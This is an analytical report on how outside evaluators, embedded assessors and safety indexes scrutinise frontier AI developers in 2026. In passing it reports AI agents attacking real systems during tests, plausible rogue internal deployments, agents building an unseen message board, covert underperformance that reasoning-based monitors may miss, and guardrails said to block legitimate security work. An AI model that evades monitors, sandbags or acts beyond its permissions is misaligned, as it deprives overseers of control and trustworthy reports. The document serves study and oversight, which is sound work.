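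Companies could also redact or anonymise their non-public information. METR marked a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, which it admits was a subjective judgement. It says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the cases it noted, but readers can't check this. They also can't tell exactly which models the findings cover. 80,000 Hours notes that METR did not say whether Claude Mythos Preview was among them.

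Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should not have to trust an evaluator's judgement on hard scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. By this standard, the unmarked redactions are a more serious flaw than METR's summary suggests. The terms of the November assessment of Anthropic were better in this respect, because METR could list the important evidence it could not discuss.

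METR also left out some unflattering claims when they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR explains that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Omitting weak claims is good practice, but METR would presumably have worried less about keeping weak claims that flattered a company, so the report may make the companies look somewhat better than the full evidence would.

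These limits mostly bias the assessment in the same direction, so they do little to weaken its alarming finding that small rogue deployments were plausible. METR reached that finding under terms that favoured the companies, and all four let it stand, though it was based on their information. The claim that highly robust rogue deployments were out of reach is more open to doubt, because it depends on nothing important being missing from that information.

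The questionnaire may undermine that claim more than any of the limits on publication. Cotra writes that it left no room to discover "unknown unknowns". METR could ask about dangers it had already thought of, but a fixed set of questions could easily miss something like the message board that OpenAI's agents later built. When METR could discuss the material with more people, those people raised many new considerations. However, much of the evidence for the reassuring claim came from METR's own tests, and agents that made obvious mistakes in those tests were unlikely to be secretly expert at evading investigators.

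### The planned repeat

METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. As of December 5, there was no public sign that it had begun. The autumn risk assessments listed in METR's *Updates* each dealt with one company, and they included two reviews of Anthropic's August report. Funding doesn't look like the obstacle, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, partly for risk assessments. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that nothing has started, because METR worked on the first round for months before publishing any findings. But the first report describes agents as they were in February and March, and METR expected the reassuring half of that report to go out of date within months.

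## Evaluators who work inside the companies

An embedded evaluator, who works in a company's office with a staff account, can come across things that no one would have thought to ask about in a questionnaire. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to admit embedded evaluators, but on quite different terms.

### From the pledges to the agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI had already let individual outsiders in for short, narrow jobs. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

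In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a broader and more permanent arrangement in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI. A company that promises to slow down will worry that its rivals are only pretending to, so Amodei wanted outsiders in each company to check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in which he asks every frontier developer to give a team of evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers.

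Other chief executives responded within days. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18, cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as further calls for embedding outsiders. Altman pledged on September 12 to give outside researchers "employee level" access, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

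Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and a workspace. 春夏冬 (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what the evaluators publish, according to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

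OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements for four assessors. One of them, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six | Six | — | Number not given; OpenAI must approve them | Interpretability researchers |
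| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Two assessments | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitors | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Systems opened | Internal tools and systems | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models with their written reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts, safety case documents | Model internals |
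| Redaction | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| Delay | — | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI can request one |
| Right to disclose limits | Yes | Yes | — | Yes, including refused requests | — |
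| Payment | None, but free use of models | — | None, by METR's policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing | — |

Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that only OpenAI uses, but they cannot publish any results about it, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The public will therefore learn nothing from Transluce about the models that outsiders know least about. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least some people with authority over the company will see those results.

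Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, lets it publish a fact learned in conversation with staff only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo cannot find the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions.

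METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but for now only on one training run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use it to make their models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair. It may be useful, but it is closer to helping with the product than to assessing it from outside.

### Altman's pledge

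OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a separate set of company promises. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of September 12.

On a generous reading, OpenAI is still working towards fulfilling that pledge. It calls the agreements a first phase, and Transluce says the two organisations plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. Companies also have some reason to start small, since every outsider with access is another target for thieves. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

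The less generous reading is that OpenAI has retreated. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says OpenAI appears to be walking back Altman's promise. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers consider the conditions unacceptable.

The argument sharpened in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, then complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

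Under the terms announced in November, OpenAI has not given outsiders employee-like access. Two of its four assessors, who know the terms better than anyone else outside the company, have publicly called them inadequate. OpenAI may still widen the access. But if Meinke is right about the scope, Apollo cannot properly test the four claims it set out to examine. For example, Apollo would need records of internal use, not just records of one part of training, to judge whether models have attempted subversion during that use.

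### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

METR published the first major result of closer access on November 5. It had tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to test each model and prepare safeguards for the next.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work, from August 12 to October 29, by METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Most of this work took place before Anthropic announced the arrangement for six METR staff. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased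 models.

The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into a single number. METR compared the rate at which AECI scores had risen since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
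| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A speed of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models improved about as much in one year as they previously would have in nearly two. METR offers two explanations for why the figure across all developers is lower. The scores of Anthropic's older models may have understated their abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less to the tests than its rivals do. All these figures describe progress on well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower.

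METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more productive researchers' labour would have to become to double the pace of AI progress. A model's capability depends on the computing used to train it and on the methods used. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour alone must become four to nine times as productive, because progress in methods grows only with the square root of labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is tenfold. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report. Cotra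 works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Others think that AI deserves less of the credit. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing does not explain the acceleration. But companies also use computing for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more of it as AI made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli uses a model in which

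progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment computing^0.45

In this model, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both labour and experiment computing doubles the rate of progress. Tadepalli estimates that allowing for the extra computing reduces AI's share to less than half. The disagreement is partly about what to credit to AI, because one could also include the gains from computing that Anthropic bought only because AI had made it more useful.

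Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because METR's reasons for its 80% figure are missing from the public text. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, particularly for a company that wants the industry to slow down, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR on the points where its inside access mattered most.

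METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had found no clear obstacle to further acceleration, and other researchers would most want to check that finding. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

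### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the cause.

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had probably met it already. In its amended filing of November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

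Under the policy, an expectation is enough, but the choice of grounds still matters. If the doubling had already happened, outsiders would ask when it happened and whether Anthropic should have announced it sooner. Outsiders can also check a measurement more easily than a forecast, at least if they can see the data.

METR's assessment may have influenced the announcement, but the dates do not show that it did. Anthropic had to read the text before publication to redact it, so it probably knew the main findings when it wrote the more cautious filing.

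### How independent the evaluators are

AP (2026) called METR "an independent monitoring group" when reporting the acceleration finding. The main dispute about embedding is whether evaluators who depend on a company's cooperation can be called independent.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, which more than 100 people signed, sets five minimum conditions:

1. Independence: evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
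2. Variety: companies embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with staff.
3. Transparency: evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board. Companies can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
4. Protection: companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding would survive a dispute.
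5. Access: evaluators can see what senior employees doing similar risk assessments can see, and can talk to staff privately. There are exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties.

The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and people from Transluce, METR and other organisations that want this access. Those organisations have a stake in the fifth condition, though the first would restrict them too.

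The letter also recommends AEF-1, the forum's standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce plans to use it in its final report to document the terms it worked under. A shared format would make it much harder for a company to use one phrase for very different arrangements, as the term "employee-like" has allowed.

Anthropic's terms for METR nearly meet the condition on access. Its redactions were for a purpose the forum accepts, but the forum would also put a time limit on them. OpenAI's terms for Transluce meet the demand for contact with the board. The ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is harder to reconcile with the letter, because it covers even results that reveal no secrets.

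Gyges argues that METR could not be a meaningful check on Anthropic even with excellent access. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small to keep track of a company with thousands, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

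METR's funding has also drawn criticism. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof.

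METR's published work partly answers the complaint about social ties. METR has criticised Anthropic's safety arguments and even objected to the phrase "less than two", which an evaluator under the company's influence would probably have let pass. But readers cannot see the criticisms that an evaluator softened or never wrote down, and the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack admitted that worries about future access had influenced some of their drafting.

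The objection about size is weaker, because auditors do not watch everything a company does, and fewer than three full-time people were enough to investigate one important question in eleven weeks. They could not have done the same for security, monitoring and biological risk at once, but METR can hire more staff with the money it has raised this year, and Anthropic is bringing in other evaluators.

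METR depends on AI companies for free use of their models, since it would otherwise have to pay for that use or do less work. It acknowledges that companies give it access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. In the acceleration assessment, it used them mostly to analyse data. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

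Anthropic can end METR's access, an objection that applies to any voluntary arrangement and that METR cannot answer by publishing anything. METR has claimed less for itself than some of its supporters have claimed for it. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". On this point, Gyges disagrees more with Amodei's comparison to bank supervision than with METR's description of itself.

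### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that evaluators could be fully independent and read every company document, and still have no valid way to tell whether a model would turn against its developer. Cotra calls the science of this risk "to put it generously, nascent". There are no settled methods for measuring it, and companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify. She therefore worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than evaluators know how to do. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, similarly says evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

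METR's work at Anthropic supports this argument. METR's staff saw far more than the public did, but they and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about what the data meant.

Apollo Research agrees that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which embedded evaluators then try to verify or refute. This gives the access a purpose and makes it easier to see what is missing. The scientific problem remains, because evaluators still need a test that a dangerous model would fail.

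In its letter, the forum asks companies for candid private conversations with staff, but the letter's protection against retaliation covers only the evaluators. An employee who reveals something embarrassing could still face retaliation, and may therefore say less.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. In the United States, those supervisors have legal powers that METR and OpenAI's assessors lack.

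| | US bank examiner | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The law requires the bank to allow it | The company agrees to it and can stop agreeing |
| Records | All of the bank's affairs | What the company opens |
| Questions | Can question bank officers under oath; obstructing an examination is a crime | Staff answer because the company asks them to |
| Consequences | The agency can order changes, fine the bank and remove its managers | Can publish and, in some cases, go to the board |
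| Conflicts of interest | Law restricts loans from the bank and senior examiners' moves to jobs there | The evaluator's own policy and the terms of the agreement |
| Publication | Findings are normally confidential | Can publish after redaction |

Gyges writes that bank regulators will send employees to prison. Regulators actually refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, but evaluators have no comparable power. Their advantage is the freedom to publish, which matters more for them because no agency will act on their findings. Heavy redaction therefore does more damage in AI evaluation than in banking, where the regulator sees everything even though the public doesn't.

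National banks pay the fees that fund their main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Industry funding does less harm to a regulator's independence when a bank cannot withhold its fees after a bad report. Frontier developers could fund evaluators on the same principle, through a compulsory levy that someone else distributes. Until such a levy exists, METR's refusal to take developers' cash is a sensible substitute, though it leaves METR dependent on donors.

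Embedded evaluators could monitor a company's pacing commitments without any of an examiner's powers. EconoTimes reported on December 4 that Anthropic had delayed its next frontier pretraining run, the long first stage of training a new model, until at least January 2027. An evaluator with access to the company's computing records could check whether it keeps to that date. If Anthropic started early, METR could tell the public, subject to redaction, but could not order the company to stop.

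## How experts have judged companies and their deployments

Most outside assessors report on one model or one claim and leave readers to decide whether the company acted well. Some experts make that judgement themselves, about whole companies or particular releases. The best-known judgements of companies are the grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose fourth edition came out in July 2026.

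### How the AI Safety Index works

The index covers nine companies. It sorts 37 indicators, each a set of facts about one practice, into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies risks and who is responsible for them |
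| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions to models, incident reporting, positions on AI laws |

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not.

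Seven unpaid outside experts then graded the companies. They included the computer scientists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, the governance scholar Robert Trager of Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, founder of the youth advocacy group Encode. Each expert graded only the domains they knew well and decided how to weight the indicators within each domain.

Each letter has a numerical value, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. If three reviewers gave a company B (3.0), C+ (2.3) and C (2.0) in one domain, its score there would be 2.43. The overall letters appear to be rounded down, since Anthropic got a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is closer to a B- (2.7).

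| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk Assessment | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Existential Safety was the weakest domain. The top three companies did better than the rest because of their research and support for outside researchers, but the reviewers found no explicit safety strategy even at these companies. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". Another objected to relying on methods that inspect a model's internals, because detecting a problem does not prevent it.

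### What a C+ says about a deployment

Anthropic's C+ means that seven experts found its documented practices mediocre on average, though better than its rivals'. The grade does not show that any particular Claude model is moderately safe to use. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* similarly calls the index more useful for judging how a vendor governs itself than for ranking products.

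The average combines largely unrelated practices. A company can raise its score by publishing its models' standing instructions, which does nothing to stop an agent from breaking out of a test. Anthropic's C+ also covers all of its models, whether they are available to everyone or only to a few vetted partners.

The index also goes out of date quickly. The institute based its grades on evidence that ended in early June, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the month the grades were published. Nobody could have predicted that attack from a C grade. The institute's recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use, rather than after, was much more relevant. For this reason, the written findings are generally more useful than the letter grades.

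Small differences between letter grades mean very little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and if five reviewers graded each domain, two of them could have closed that gap by each raising one grade a single step. The weights matter more. If Existential Safety counted for half of the total, Anthropic's published letters would average about 2.05, a C. The top three companies would stay in the same order, so the ranking at the top is more robust than the grades.

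The most serious objection to the index is that it rewards disclosure, a weakness the institute acknowledges. The institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it could not grade how well companies protect their weights because they rarely reveal this. Information Sharing makes up a sixth of the total, and one of its indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

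Still, disclosure explains only part of the rankings. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and it fell from fourth place to seventh, but the reviewers also cited gaps in its testing, as well as reports that its Grok model had produced sexualised images of people, including minors. Disclosure also has some value in itself, because outsiders can't check a practice they don't know about.

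Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* also objects that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Krueger, for example, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

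A panel of worried experts will probably grade every company harshly, which lowers the letter grades more than it changes the ranking. The effect is likely largest in Existential Safety, where a reviewer who doubts that anyone can control superintelligence has little reason to grade any plan well. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the reviewers disagreed. But it publishes the evidence it gave them, which a sceptic can use to reach a different grade.

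Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in their own safety controls. The complaint is fair for indicators such as protecting safeguards from retraining, where no publisher of open weights can score well, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework.

Other ratings are narrower. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks. Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch tracked how developers try to avert catastrophe, and its last major update was in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though not its scores, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

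### Restricting Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a consortium meant to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them with similar models. Anthropic could not have used an index grade to decide what to do with the model. In *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, DeepLearning.AI reports that Anthropic published 244 pages about the model and announced no plans to sell it. Anthropic had never published such a document for a model it was not releasing commercially.

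The software developer Simon Willison supported Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers on the day it was announced, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). He reports that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If Anthropic had released it to everyone that day, attackers and defenders would have gained access at the same time, and repairing a flaw across millions of machines usually takes longer than exploiting it on one.

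Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* asks whether the coalition could fix the internet before other developers caught up. The column discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level in the UK institute's tests, so the head start over other leading developers was short. Its value depends on how many of the flaws the partners had repaired by then, which is a better measure of success than the number they had found.

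The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that policymakers were focusing too narrowly on misuse and should also ask what such a model will do by itself when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. Restricting access to approved customers does not address that risk. In the following months, agents from several companies attacked real systems during tests, which strongly supports the paper's argument. The argument is a reason to add other precautions, but not a reason to have released the model to everyone.

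The institute also warns about unauthorised users, a risk that grows with the number of approved organisations. If each organisation had an independent 0.2% chance per year of losing control of its access, the chance that at least one would do so in a year would be about 10% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 500. Anthropic's restriction was therefore strongest at the start, before it opened applications for its Mythos models more widely to organisations in security and biomedical research.

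### Releasing a model rated "Critical"

OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-6 Astra to the public on September 3, two days after announcing that it was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking.

OpenAI bases its case on the difference between what a model can do and what users can get it to do. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company significantly strengthened its protections because Astra had met the threshold. In August, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's reasoning and can alert security staff, who review and interrupt risky activity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI also kept the strongest hacking tools from ordinary users.

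The outsiders who tested Astra mostly judged particular claims rather than the decision to release it. The UK's AI Security Institute supported the "Critical" rating, but a correct rating does not show that the safeguards are good enough. Apollo Research did not count the low misconduct rates it found as substantial evidence of alignment. OpenAI admitted that it would probably miss covert underperformance, which is a concern because its monitors depend on the model's reasoning. The monitors may still catch an ordinary criminal whose requests are visible.

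Russell had already made a broader charge in a July statement for the Future of Life Institute. He said that companies had backed away from releasing systems only with suitable safety measures and were now "planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". OpenAI could reply that it slowed Astra's release and added safeguards because of the rating. The public evidence does not show whether the release was safe, and Russell would presumably put the burden of proof on the company.

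The reaction to GPT-6.2 Astra in November was similar. Mowshowitz worried mainly that OpenAI was getting worse at telling whether the model was aligned, and less about its hacking ability. The public version's tighter safeguards are a reasonable defense against misuse by customers, but they don't address this worry, because approved security users get the same underlying model.

### Deciding that Claude Mythos 5.2 was below the line

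Anthropic's November 9 decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 concerned CB-2, one of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to Anthropic's document on the previous version, Mythos 5.1, a CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and placed Mythos 5.2 below it too.

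*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence. Teams worked with the model for 16 hours on a task about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals, and graders scored their reports.

| Finding | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| No report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Below the threshold |
| The model misjudged which details mattered and how new its ideas were | Below the threshold |
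| Graders thought the work would take 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | A large and growing benefit |
| 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished in time without it | A large benefit |

Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the model made the teams about seven times as fast. That estimate is a guess, not a comparison with teams that worked without the model, and people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. The low feasibility scores are better evidence, but they may understate what the model makes possible. The teams reported significant problems with the product and its tools, which were not necessarily caused by the model, and a determined group with months to spare could fix such problems.

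Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and thinks there is only a small chance that this modest improvement crossed the threshold. He objects to the method, in which Anthropic collects many numbers, sees them rise and then decides by feel. He wants the company to explain what higher number would have crossed the threshold. At some point a model will bring a sudden jump, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

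That criticism is hard to answer, because results can show that a model is below the line only if some result would count as crossing it. Anthropic had also revised the definition in August. Mowshowitz reads the new wording as covering only whether a model can replace scarce experts. He accepts that as the main danger but worries about ignoring other routes.

*Review of the CB risk determination*, which examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that Anthropic depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Such tests are slow, which makes them poorly suited to models that arrive every couple of months. The newest automated CB-2 test it identified dated from May. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the two thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. For example, Anthropic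 could announce in advance that a feasibility score of 5 would bring in outside reviewers. It would then have to act on a rise in the score before anyone had to decide whether the model had crossed a red line.

Mowshowitz was much harsher about another conclusion in the same document, that the model did not meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. He thought METR's finding of a roughly twofold acceleration was evidence that it did. Anthropic seemed to concede much of his point the day after the launch, when it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

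### Four positions and what would change them

Behind these disputes lie four broad positions. People can hold more than one, and several of the experts above do.

OpenAI and Anthropic act on the view that staged release with outside testing is adequate. No laboratory can predict everything millions of users will try, so a company learns more by opening access in steps, giving vetted users the strongest abilities first. If it withholds a model, a less careful rival will probably release a similar one within months. OpenAI points out that its framework already guided it through an earlier transition in 2025, when its models approached a lower threshold for biology. In his commentary on Anthropic's August report, Mowshowitz judged that both companies' decisions about what to release and when had seemed good so far.

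People who hold this view should change their minds if a serious attack gets past the safeguards of a model that had passed every stage, or if evidence shows that the stages are too short for anyone to learn from them. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing its rating, and the UK institute published the Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched.

METR and Apollo Research argue that models must be assessed before internal deployment, because the danger begins there. The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence for their view. Another example is "Model 2", an unreleased model described in Anthropic's August report. It scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally, so assessments tied to public launches would never cover it, even though Mowshowitz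 considers it probably the best model in the world.

A long record of closely monitored internal use without serious incidents would weaken this position, provided outsiders could confirm that the monitors covered everything and caught planted attacks. One such year at one company would not be enough, because by the 3/n rule, 52 weeks without an incident are compatible with a weekly risk of almost 6%. The record would have to cover many companies and years, or include near misses, which are more informative because they are more common.

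The most radical position is that developers should not judge their own systems at all. The index's panel comes close to this, arguing that the credibility of frontier AI safety "can no longer rest on self-governance". A company that has spent billions on a model sets the threshold, designs the test, interprets the result and profits if the model stays below the threshold, so even an honest company will be biased towards that result. Mowshowitz expects that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, developers will change the threshold or find a way round it. He also notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but did not.

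The record is more mixed than this position suggests. In June, Anthropic rated the alignment risk from Mythos 5 as "very low". By September, it had raised the rating to "low" for the next version, citing incidents during cybersecurity tests. Its first judgement was too confident, but it corrected it in public. OpenAI gave Astra a rating that made the launch harder. Mowshowitz, who had no stake in the answer, agreed with Anthropic on biology.

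Blind comparisons could properly test the argument for taking launch decisions away from developers, and defenders of self-assessment should accept the same test. Outsiders would receive the developer's evidence without its conclusion and write down their own verdict before seeing the company's. The argument would be much weaker if the two verdicts agreed in many cases, including some where the answer delayed a launch, and much stronger if the developers' errors consistently favoured release.

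Critics of restriction argue that it does defenders and the public more harm than good. They say attackers need to wait only a few months for an open model of similar ability, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software goes without the best tool for finding flaws today. In a statement to Axios, Mistral also objected to "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Claude Fable 5, writes in One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* that its guardrails essentially prevented any use for cybersecurity. Axios reports that Astra's safeguards may also block legitimate work unrelated to security.

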